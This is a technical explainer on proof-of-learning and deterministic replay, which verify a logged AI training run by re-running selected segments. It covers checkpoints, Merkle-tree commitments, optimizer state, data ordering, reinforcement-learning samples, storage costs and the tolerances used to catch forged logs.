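# Proof-of-learning and deterministic replay: checking a logged AI training run by re-running parts of it

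## What a training log is and what replay could add to it

Proof-of-learning and deterministic replay are methods for checking how an AI model was trained. In both, the party training the model (the trainer) keeps a log during training. A second party, the verifier, then re-runs parts of the training and compares the results with the log. Proof-of-learning, which dates from 2021, requires only a close match, while deterministic replay requires the results to be identical to the last bit. An exact match is difficult to achieve because the GPUs that do the arithmetic can add the same numbers in different orders, which leads to different rounding.

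*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof of learning and the verification of training data among the open problems of verification. It uses "verification" to mean the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system, including claims about how it was developed.

### One step of training

A language model is, for present purposes, a very long list of numbers (its weights) and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict text. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time. Each adjustment is one training step. The software draws a batch of examples from the training data, runs the model on them, and measures how far off the predictions are; that measure is the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved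 slightly. Finally it shifts each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, the paper that introduced the scheme of that name, write the simplest form of this update as

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla L(W_{i-1})$$

where $W_{i-1}$ stands for the weights before the step, $L$ for the average loss on the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. If a weight stands at 0.500, its gradient on this batch is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new value is 0.498. One full pass through the training data is an epoch.

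Large runs use a more elaborate rule. The optimizer, the part of the software that applies the update, typically also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in the update. Each step is still a computation with definite inputs and a definite output, so someone else with the same inputs can repeat it to check the result.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a small language model. The training took 80,957 steps and nearly 28 days of computing on 48 GPUs. For most of the run, each step processed about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and took 28 seconds.

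### What the trainer writes down

The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. Trainers already do this so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run, and Jia and colleagues rely on the habit to keep their scheme's overhead low. Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into about 810 segments, each between two consecutive checkpoints.

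Besides the checkpoints, a training log normally holds the order in which the run consumed the data, the settings (such as learning rate, batch size and random seed), the code, and readings such as the loss and gradient size at each step. A careful log also records mishaps. Donaghy and colleagues report that two batches produced gradients so large that the software skipped ten updates, and that engineering faults forced them to restart from an earlier checkpoint several times. Some steps ran again after each restart, and the team checked that the second pass agreed with the first, so it was already replaying parts of its own run.

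Some developers now publish much of this material. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released its model Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026 along with earlier checkpoints, code, configuration and training logs. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the release included the data for the main training phase, but the data for the final phase is still being prepared. Outsiders cannot re-run that phase until the data is published.

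Even a detailed training log is the developer's own account of what it did. In January 2026 the Korean company Upstage was accused of copying its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, which KoreaTechDesk identifies as Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air, and training it further. Upstage's chief executive denied this and called a briefing, where he showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online, Digital Today reported. Nothing in those reports suggests that the logs were false, but people looking at a loss curve on a screen can't tell whether it came from a training run or was made up.

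### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Cryptographic hashing offers a partial remedy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a single number or a checkpoint of many gigabytes. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government specification for such functions, calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two files that share one. Changing even one bit of a file will almost certainly change its hash.

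This lets a trainer commit to a record by publishing its hash, then keep the record private and reveal it later. Anyone can then hash the revealed record and check whether the result matches the published hash. If the record is short and easy to guess, such as a loss value with a few decimals, an outsider could hash guesses until one matches. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

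A run with hundreds of checkpoints would need hundreds of published hashes. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. The trainer hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on upward until a single hash, the root, remains. With four checkpoints, C0 to C3, and H for the hash function, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root = H(p, q)
                /              \
        p = H(a, b)          q = H(c, d)
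         /       \            /       \
   a = H(C0)  b = H(C1)  c = H(C2)  d = H(C3)
```

The trainer publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for C2, the trainer hands it over with two hashes, d and p. The verifier hashes C2 to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the published root. If the trainer has altered C2 since publishing the root, c will differ, and so will q and the recomputed root. The verifier doesn't need the other three checkpoints. The saving grows with the size of the tree. For Open-1B, which has about 810 checkpoints, ten extra hashes would be enough to check any one of them.

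Now suppose that the trainer never ran the steps between C1 and C2. It added some plausible noise to C1, saved the result as C2, and built the tree on that. Every check in the last paragraph still passes, because the root only commits the trainer to a file, and this file was already false when the trainer hashed it. Xia and colleagues state this limit and demonstrate it in an experiment. They fine-tuned a model of seven billion parameters for 100 steps, falsified the log to record the size of the weight change at step 35 as zero, and then sealed the log with valid hashes. The false entry was detected only when the verifier re-ran the step and got a change of about 0.085.

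Public logs of website certificates have the same limit. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such logs, which are built on Merkle trees and record the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The logs do not stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate. They work because the owner of a website knows which certificates it requested and can spot any others. With a training log, however, only the trainer knows what checkpoint C2 should contain, so the verifier has to compute it.

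### Who checks whom

The need for such a check comes up in three settings, and the cheat to fear is different in each.

In the first, a client pays somebody else to do the training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that wants a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on its own teaching material but lacks the machines. The company it hires could save money by stopping early. It could also insert misinformation or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular prompt. The client may check the work itself or appoint an auditor. If the two sides disagree, a judge may have to decide, and the judge will probably have very little computing power. The client supplied the data and the instructions, so the verifier has the advantage of knowing what the trainer should have done.

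In an ownership dispute, two parties hold the same model, or nearly the same, and each claims to have trained it. Jia and colleagues analyse a version in which the verifier is a legal authority and the dishonest party is a thief who has the finished weights, and even the training data, but did not do the training. The thief needs to produce a false log with less computation than training would take. The proof-of-learning literature calls such a log a spoof.

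In the last setting, an outsider checks a developer's own run. The outsider could be a regulator, a customer, or another government that wants to know whether a rival has kept to an agreement. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that an audit is much better informed if the auditor knows the training data, but that a developer who reports its own data could falsify the report. Here the dishonest trainer has done the training and wants to hide part of it. Such a trainer may hardly care how much computation a false log takes, so making forgery computationally demanding is not enough. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for protection against any computationally feasible forgery, which is stricter than what proof-of-learning demands.

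### Four claims that a log might support

People who offer a training log as evidence may have any of these claims in mind:

1. These steps, on this data and with these settings, lead from checkpoint A to checkpoint B.
2. The trainer used only the data it declared.
3. Nothing else was done to the model.
4. This party trained it first.

Replay directly tests only the claim about the steps from A to B. The verifier loads A, runs the logged steps and checks whether they produce B. If they do, the log is right about that segment, in the sense that the declared procedure produces the declared result.

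The same test gives some support to the claim about data. Undeclared examples change the gradients, so the logged weights at the end of the segment won't match the replayed ones. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment of a training run for GPT-2, a small language model. In one case they added 50 percent more of the same kind of text, and in another only 5 percent of computer code. Re-running the segment exposed both additions. But the verifier has to choose a segment that was tampered with, so a trainer who tampers with only a few may well escape detection. A successful replay also shows only that the declared data is sufficient to get from A to B, and some other data might have led to B as well. Choi and colleagues treat ruling this out as a separate requirement, which they call uniqueness, and replay by itself does not meet it.

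Showing that nothing else was done to the model is even harder, because the log may leave things out. The crudest trick is to present the finished model's weights as the random starting weights, which leaves no training steps for a replay to check. The Upstage affair involved a similar accusation, that the run had started from another company's weights. Replaying a few segments from the middle of the run would not have settled it, because the verifier would also have had to check where the first checkpoint came from.

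An unbroken chain of replayed steps gives much stronger evidence. If verifiers replay every step from a properly random start to the released weights, and every result matches exactly, the released model is what the declared data and settings produce, whatever else the trainer did in private. Donaghy and colleagues set this standard for Open-1B, with many volunteers each checking a few steps. The whole run is summarized in a single hash, which identifies the run but doesn't prove that the model was trained as declared, so their claim that it does is overstated. The proof has to come from the replays, and it is only as complete as the share of the 80,957 steps that somebody has checked.

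Replay can't show who trained a model first, because anyone who holds a copy of a true log can pass the test with it. Jia and colleagues therefore have the trainer encrypt the log, sign it, and either timestamp it or post it to a public ledger, so that any later copy will have a later date.

### The audit from start to finish

Re-running everything would verify more than re-running a sample, but it takes too much computing power to do routinely. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did so would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a sketch of how one state might verify another's large training runs, therefore has the verifier re-run only selected segments, as in proof-of-learning.

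In an audit of this sort, the trainer records checkpoints, data order and settings during the run, in enough detail that somebody else could resume from any checkpoint. The trainer commits to this record by publishing its Merkle root. The verifier then picks random segments to check, so the trainer cannot know in advance which parts of the log have to be true. The trainer reveals those parts of the log, and the verifier checks them against the root and replays each segment from its starting checkpoint. The verifier compares the resulting weights with those in the log, either allowing a small difference or, if both sides control their hardware tightly enough, requiring identical bits. A match means that the log was right about that segment. If there is a mismatch and the trainer contests it, Srivastava and colleagues have the two sides compare hashes down their Merkle trees to find the first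 checkpoint on which they differ. A judge can then redo that small piece of the work and penalise the trainer for incorrect training or the verifier for a false alarm.

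## Recording enough to restart training at any point

To replay a segment, a verifier must start from the same state as the trainer and use the same inputs. If the log leaves out anything that affected the result, the replay will end in a different state, and an honest trainer will appear to have cheated.

Jia and colleagues define the proof-of-learning record as a tuple of four lists, $(\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$, indexed by training step. $\mathbb{W}$ holds the weights, which the trainer saves every $k$ steps, leaving the other entries empty. $\mathbb{I}$ holds the indices of the examples in each batch, and $\mathbb{H}$ holds a hash of those examples, which Jia and colleagues call a signature. $\mathbb{A}$ holds auxiliary settings such as the learning rate, the optimizer and the model's architecture.

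Without the indices and settings, a verifier wouldn't know which examples to train on or how far to move the weights. The hashes matter when the data is private and the trainer hands over examples only on request. Unless the hashes were published beforehand, a trainer with a false log could wait to hear which segment the verifier had picked, then look for examples that happen to lead from one false checkpoint to the next.

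Such a record is enough for the simplest update rule, where the new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch and the learning rate. But most large runs use an optimizer that also stores information about earlier gradients, so the new weights depend on that information too.

### The full training state

Xia and colleagues therefore save the full training state at every checkpoint:

| Part of the state | What goes wrong without it |
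|---|---|
| Weights | The replay has nowhere to start |
| Optimizer moments (running averages of past gradients and of their squares) | The first updates have the wrong size and often the wrong direction |
| Optimizer step counter | The optimizer scales its averages wrongly |
| Scheduler position | The replay uses a learning rate from another point in the run |
| Random-number state | Random choices differ, such as which parts of the model to switch off for a step (dropout) |
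| Data cursor (the place in the data) | The replay trains on the wrong examples |

The moments are easy to overlook, because nobody needs them to use the finished model. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, computes for each weight

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

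where $g_t$ is the gradient, $m$ and $v$ are the two moments, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The divisions on the right correct for the fact that both averages start at zero, and they hardly matter after the first hundred steps or so.

Open-1B uses Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Suppose that late in such a run, a weight's running averages of the gradient and squared gradient are $m = 0.1$ and $v = 4$, and the next gradient is 2. Then $m$ becomes 0.29, $v$ stays at 4, and the weight moves by $0.29/\sqrt{4}$, or about 0.15 times the learning rate. If the verifier restores only the weights and restarts Adam with both averages at zero, the bias-corrected averages after this gradient are 2 and 4, and the weight moves by the full learning rate, about seven times too far. Nearly every other weight will also move by the full learning rate on that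 first step, whatever its history.

Xia and colleagues checked that their verifier detects such errors. They altered the optimizer moments in one copy of an honest log and the data position in another, then recomputed the hashes so that the seal looked valid. The verifier rejected both. They also removed hashes from the record one at a time. Without the hash of the training specification, a trainer could swap in a different base model undetected. Without the batch hash, it could use undeclared batches, and without the checkpoint hash, it could forge the last checkpoint.

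Recording a seed may not be enough to reproduce the random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that one seed gives different random numbers on different kinds of chip, and that on an NVIDIA GPU the numbers also depend on how the work is split up. Their generator computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so it has no running state to save.

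The system in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) resets the random number generators so often that a few bytes are enough to restore them. It is designed to remove chosen examples from a model by replaying its training without them. GPUs often process a batch in smaller pieces, called microbatches, and add up the gradients before updating the weights. For each microbatch, the system writes a 32-byte record of the random seed, the learning rate actually applied, the step number, and whether an update follows. A separate file lists the examples in order. Using the records, this list, and a starting checkpoint, Abdullah X exactly reproduced the weights and optimizer state of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. The records and list together took 4.1 MB, about 0.04 percent of the size of the starting checkpoint.

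### The order of the data

Data loaders, the programs that feed examples to the GPUs, usually supply them in the same order every time on the same cluster. But the order changes if the number of GPUs changes, because each GPU has its own share of the data, random-number generator and queue of examples fetched in advance. A verifier with one GPU would therefore get different batches than a trainer with 48. The trainer would also get different batches if it lost a machine and continued with fewer.

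Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order before any GPU is involved. In Open-1B the order depends only on the seed and the corpus manifests, which list what the training data contains:

1. One random-number generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics.
2. A second shuffles the files within each source. Its seed combines the run's seed, a hash of the source's name and the epoch number.
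3. A third shuffles the documents within each file, with the file added to the seed.

The software joins the documents end to end, cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, and then divides the windows among the GPUs. With $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of $m$ divided by $R$. Window 50 goes to GPU 2 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 18 in a cluster of 32, but it holds the same text and belongs to the same training step in both.

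Python's built-in hash function gives different values each time the program starts, so a data loader that relied on it would reshuffle the data after every crash. Open-1B uses SHA-256 instead. Besides a position, its data cursor has to record how many documents the run has taken from each source, the epoch counters, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the leftover text not yet cut into a window. Without the leftover text, a resumed run would cut every later window in the wrong place.

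The grouping of examples into batches matters as well as their order. When Abdullah X removed examples from a run, leaving their places empty gave exactly the intended weights, but repacking the remaining examples into full batches gave different ones. The log must also record the layout of the cluster, even for Open-1B, because the replay program has to add up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.

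### The starting weights

The verifier cannot learn where the first checkpoint came from by replaying segments. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, Jia and colleagues apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. The test finds the largest gap, over all values $x$, between the share of the layer's weights below $x$ and the share expected under the claimed random distribution. The layer fails if weights drawn from that distribution would produce a gap at least this large less than 1 percent of the time.

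The test is very sensitive to training. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed it after 7 training steps on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. Both were still barely better than guessing at that point. The trainer must choose its distribution from a public list, because otherwise it could invent one to fit weights that somebody had already trained.

Testing every layer will also produce false alarms. At the 1 percent significance level, an honest model with 50 independent layers would have about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one test. The verifier can compensate by lowering the level, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of layers.

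Logging the seed and the code that generates the starting weights gives a better check, because the verifier can regenerate the weights and compare them directly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes doing this for DataDecide, a set of models whose checkpoints were released without their training settings. The researchers reconstructed the settings from the developer's scripts and recovered the starting weights and data order exactly. But when they trained twice with the same seed, code and settings, the two runs differed from each other about as much as their reproduction differed from the released run. The remaining difference probably came from the GPUs' arithmetic, which no list of inputs can capture.

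Many runs start from an existing model. A thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. Jia and colleagues therefore require a chain of proofs, in which the log for the new model comes with a previously published log for the model it started from, and so on back to random weights. The chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for each log, so if honest logs pass 95 percent of the time, a chain of three passes only about 86 percent of the time. The verifier can keep a list of logs it has already accepted, so it does not have to recheck a popular base model for every model built on it.

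Most developers of base models publish no such log, so in practice the base model's own training often can't be checked this way. Systems for checking fine-tuning therefore provide a weaker guarantee. *OVIG* (2026), for example, ties the sequence of saved states to a declared starting checkpoint at one end and the returned model at the other. This establishes which model the trainer started from, but not how that model was made.

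### Crashes, skipped steps and manual changes

A run that lasts for weeks rarely follows its original plan, and the log has to record every departure from the plan as an input. After a crash, the trainer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats some steps, so the log has two versions of them. In Open-1B the two versions agreed, but in an ordinary run they will usually differ slightly. The final model descends from only one version, and the log must identify which.

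Open-1B's training software automatically skipped five updates if the size of the gradient exceeded 5. A replay can apply the same rule, as long as the checkpoint records how many skips remain. The first bad batch came at step 1,782. If it had come at step 1,798, the checkpoint at step 1,800 would have been saved partway through the skipped updates.

The log must also record whether "skipped" means that the optimizer ran with a gradient of zero or did not run at all. Abdullah X notes that the two are different. With a zero gradient, Adam's first moment shrinks but keeps changing the weights, the step counter advances, and weight decay (a standard rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step) still applies.

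Planned changes during training can also cause replay errors. Open-1B raised its batch size in two stages, from 3.1 million to 9.4 million tokens per step, and based its learning rate on the number of tokens consumed. A verifier who calculated the learning rate from the step number alone would get it wrong.

Manual changes are harder because they can't be predicted from the code. If an engineer halves the learning rate at step 30,000, or raises the share of code in the data, the log must include the new value and the exact step at which it took effect. Recording the learning rate at every step, as Abdullah X does, captures changes to it automatically. A change in the data mix affects every later choice of source, so the verifier needs the new proportions to rebuild the stream. If bugs are fixed during the run, the log must also show which version of the code was used for each stretch.

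### Samples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a reward, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely. These attempts, or samples, don't exist before the run, so a seed and a list of files can't reproduce them.

The trainer has to log the samples and their rewards, because a verifier usually can't regenerate the same samples from the logged weights. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the code that computes one of a language model's main operations, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Once one token differs, the rest of the sample may also change, and so may its reward.

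It also has to log how likely the model was to produce each token. Many methods weight a token by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}$$

where $a$ is the token, $h$ is the text before it, $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the current weights, and $\mu$ is its probability when the model generated it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training AI agents, stores $\mu$ with each sample, because the programs for generating text and for training can assign slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. Suppose the logged value is 0.20, the current probability is 0.30, and a later recalculation of $\mu$ gives 0.25. The ratio should be 1.5, but the replay would use 1.2. The method also builds each batch from whichever samples finish next, so the make-up of a batch depends on timing, and the trainer must log that as well.

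The log should record which version of the model produced each sample, because trainers discard samples from versions that are too old and a verifier needs to know which weights to test a sample against. How much to record depends on the system. *T1* (2026) describes one in which no request spans two versions, so a single label per batch is enough. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025) and *Li²SAO* (2026), new weights can arrive while the model is still generating a sample, so its tokens may come from different versions. *Motif 3* (2026) tags each sample with one version but also lets unfinished samples continue after an update, so the tag can't show where in a sample the version changed.

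A verifier can replay the updates from logged samples, but a dishonest trainer could still have written some of the samples by hand or taken them from another model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) addresses a similar risk from outside workers, who generated the samples for its training run. Validators tested whether the samples came from the current model before the trainer used them. This was much faster than generating the samples again.

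Exact regeneration would be a stronger check, and recent work has made it more plausible. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) made the generating and training programs produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities, even when they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. The work was mainly meant to improve training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that a mismatch between the two programs' probabilities can destabilise a run on its own.

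Agents that use tools remain difficult, since their samples also depend on files, websites and other programs. *Belayer* (2026), a crash-recovery system for training such agents, also saves the state of this environment. It has to avoid saving in the middle of an action, when the saved files and the running program may reflect different moments. A log of what the environment returned is enough to replay only the updates. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) comes with a record designed for replay, including linked hashes of the agent's actions, a ledger of optimizer updates and the checkpoints. Its experiments were small, though, and the whole archive takes only 4.7 GB.

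### Storage

For large models, checkpoints account for most of the storage. With Adam, each parameter needs a weight and two moments. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, that makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the totals are:

| Steps between checkpoints | Number of checkpoints | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 8,400 TB |
| 10 | 10,000 | 840 TB |
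| 100 | 1,000 | 84 TB |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.4 TB |

Spacing checkpoints further apart saves storage but makes each check longer, because the verifier has to re-run the whole segment between checkpoints. For reinforcement learning, *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends a checkpoint at every step, so that the trainer and the programs generating samples still have matching weights after a crash. At 84 GB per checkpoint, a thousand steps of such a run take as much space as the 100,000-step run with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

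Jia and colleagues suggest saving 32-bit weights at 16 bits to halve the storage. That may be acceptable if the verifier tolerates small differences, but it rules out an exact replay, which needs every number at the precision the run used. Open-1B keeps its weights at 16 bits and its two optimizer moments at 32 bits during training. At those precisions, saving the weights and moments takes 10 bytes per parameter, or 70 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

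Checkpoints can take far less storage in fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues use LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Their checkpoints for a 7-billion-parameter model take about 61 MB each, so they can save one every five steps.

If replay is exact, the trainer can also save checkpoints rarely and keep a hash of the state after every step, as Open-1B does. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 hashes take 3.2 MB. A verifier can then replay from a distant checkpoint, comparing hashes during the replay to find the first step where they differ.

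*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, saves space by deleting checkpoints during the run. After each epoch, the scientist commits to that epoch's checkpoints, a random draw picks the segments to check, and the scientist deletes the other checkpoints. This works less well for language models, which may never finish an epoch. Open-1B was trained on only 89 percent of its data, so its trainers would have had to keep every checkpoint until the end. A trainer could instead commit and delete after every few thousand steps. But if doubts about the model arise after its release, nobody can replay training from the deleted checkpoints.

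## Comparing a replay with the log within a tolerance

A verifier with a complete log can repeat any segment of the run, but in 2021 nobody expected the repeat to match the log exactly. Proof-of-learning therefore accepts a replay that ends within a chosen tolerance of the logged checkpoint, and the check's usefulness depends on the size of that tolerance.

### The check step by step

Jia and colleagues write $E$ for the number of epochs in the run, $S$ for the training steps per epoch, $k$ for the steps between checkpoints, and $Q$ for the number of segments to replay from each epoch. The verifier proceeds as follows:

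1. Test the starting weights, or check the log of the model that the run started from.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the $Q$ segments in each epoch where they moved furthest.
3. For each of these segments, compare the training examples with their logged hashes.
4. Load the segment's starting checkpoint $W_t$ and run $k$ training steps with the logged batches and settings. Call the result $W'_{t+k}$.
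5. Measure the distance from $W'_{t+k}$ to the logged checkpoint $W_{t+k}$. This is the reproduction error, and the segment passes if

$$\varepsilon(t) = d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance. One failed segment is enough to reject the whole log. Each replay starts from a logged checkpoint, so errors from one segment don't carry over into the next.

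The most familiar choice for $d$ is the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. A small change to every weight can give the same $\ell_2$ distance as a large change to one weight. In ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, shifting every weight by 0.001 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.52, as does shifting a single weight by 0.52. Jia and colleagues therefore also report other measures, including the largest difference in any single weight.

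The verifier can't compare hashes of the replayed and logged weights, because even an honest replay produces slightly different weights and would fail. The trainer therefore has to keep the full checkpoints and hand them over. Jia and colleagues considered hashes that stay similar when the inputs are similar, but left the design of such hashes to future work.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than any error an honest trainer would produce. It also has to be smaller than the distance between two models that have nothing to do with each other. To estimate that distance, Jia and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data twice, with different random starting weights and a different batch order, and compared the finished models. They call the result the reference distance, $d_{\text{ref}}$, and require

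$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

The reference distance in $\ell_2$ was 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for the larger ResNet-50. The normalized error is the largest reproduction error divided by the reference distance. A value of 0 means a perfect replay, and a value near 1 means the replay ended about as far from the log as an unrelated model would.

The tolerance can be chosen from a wide range. In the blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) put it two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, which would make the tolerance about 0.7 for ResNet-20. But the code that Jia and colleagues released has a default tolerance of 10 for segments of 100 steps, or 14 percent of the reference distance.

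The upper limit can also be too loose for a single segment, because the reference distance separates two finished models and the weights move much less than that in one segment. If the weights move by 5 during a segment and the tolerance is 10, the logged checkpoint could be wrong by twice the segment's entire movement and still pass. *SciCheck* avoids this by dividing the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. Its verifier sets the tolerance by replaying segments of its own training run.

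Tightening the tolerance raises the risk of rejecting an honest log, because every replayed segment has to pass. Replaying two segments from each of 200 epochs requires 400 comparisons. If each honest segment passes 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, an honest log passes only 67 percent of the time. The tolerance must therefore exceed practically every error that honest training can produce, including the rare large ones.

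The 2021 paper used one fixed tolerance for the whole run, on the assumption that the noise follows the same distribution at every step. Fang, Jia and colleagues, largely the same group, call this an oversimplification in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). If some stages of training are noisier than others, a fixed tolerance has to suit the noisiest stage, which makes it too loose for the rest.

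Fang and colleagues also prove that for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. For any share of false steps the verifier is willing to let through, there is a largest tolerance that stays within that limit. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance can meet both goals. To calculate either one, the verifier would need to know how the noise behaves on the trainer's hardware and software, which the paper leaves as an open problem. The proof that a largest tolerance exists also assumes that false steps follow a probability distribution, which may not be true of steps forged deliberately.

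### Why the verifier picks the largest updates

The verifier replays $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps out of the $E \cdot S$ in the run, so the share of the training it repeats is $Qk/S$. Jia and colleagues trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps. For a run of that size the cost would be:

| Steps per segment ($k$) | Segments per epoch ($Q$) | Steps replayed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
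| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.26% |
| 12 | 1 | 2,400 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 40,000 | 51% |
| 390 | 1 | 78,000 | 100% |

The third row uses the default settings in the released code, with which checking takes about half as much compute as training. Sampling saves a lot of work only if the segments are short compared with an epoch.

It does less to keep the training data private. Every epoch passes through all the data, so repeated small samples soon cover most of it. If every example is equally likely to turn up, the chance that the verifier sees a given one is

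$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

This comes to about 40 percent of the data with one single-step segment per epoch and 99.8 percent with one 12-step segment per epoch, even though the verifier then replays only 3 percent of the run.

Jia and colleagues choose the largest updates to re-run because honest updates tend to be small. Trainers keep the learning rate low enough that a step doesn't overshoot, whereas a forger who is short of computing power has to make a large change to the weights somewhere in the log. Jia and colleagues tested this on a forgery in which the forger trains a fresh model from random weights for a while, then jumps to the stolen model and fine-tunes it for one epoch. The jump is the only step in the log that isn't genuine.

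That jump was about as long as the reference distance and much longer than any step from honest training. A verifier who replayed only the largest step in each epoch would replay 200 steps and find the jump. Picking 200 steps at random from the whole run would give a 1 in 390 chance of including it.

The rule is easy to exploit once a forger knows $Q$, as the 2021 paper acknowledges. The forger can train for $Q$ steps per epoch with an enormous learning rate, which produces genuine updates larger than the false one, and the verifier then uses all its checks on those. Jia and colleagues suggest a larger $Q$, some additional random checks, or a periodic test of the model's accuracy, which such large steps would probably reduce. Fang and colleagues point out that checking a subset is as good as checking everything only if any false update in the log implies a false one in the subset. Nobody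 has shown this for the largest updates, and it seems unlikely for a rule based on the size of each update in isolation. Xia and colleagues also use readings in the log to choose what to check, but they combine this with random sampling.

Language models pose a more basic problem, because many of them, like Open-1B, are trained for less than one epoch. A verifier who checked two 100-step segments per epoch would replay 200 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps, about the same share as in the first row of the table. For such a run, the verifier would have to define $Q$ per few hundred steps instead of per epoch.

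### How large the errors were

To find out how closely a replay can follow an honest log, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Both models trained for 200 epochs with 128 images per batch. The replays used the same starting weights, batches and settings as the original runs. The normalized $\ell_2$ errors were:

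| What the replay covered | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |

A single step is almost perfectly reproducible, but after 78,000 steps the replayed ResNet-20 was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model. Rounding differences alone were enough to cause this, because a difference in the last digit of a weight slightly changes the next gradient, which changes more weights, and so on. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) offers similar evidence, though it measured how finished models behave and not the distance between their weights. In its experiments with a similar classifier, every source of randomness it tested made the finished models vary by about the same amount.

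PyTorch, the software used for these runs, has a deterministic mode that restricts it to operations with repeatable results. Using this mode cut the error for ResNet-20 by about 40 percent but did not reduce it for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues suspected that the main source of noise in ResNet-50 was something the mode does not control.

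Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain in the blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the 2021 experiments created the log on one machine and checked it on another. Errors about ten times smaller were possible only when both steps ran on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues point out that deterministic modes generally guarantee identical results only on the same machine. The figure of 0.569 therefore probably reflects the difference between two machines, and it is poor evidence that noise is unavoidable on a single machine.

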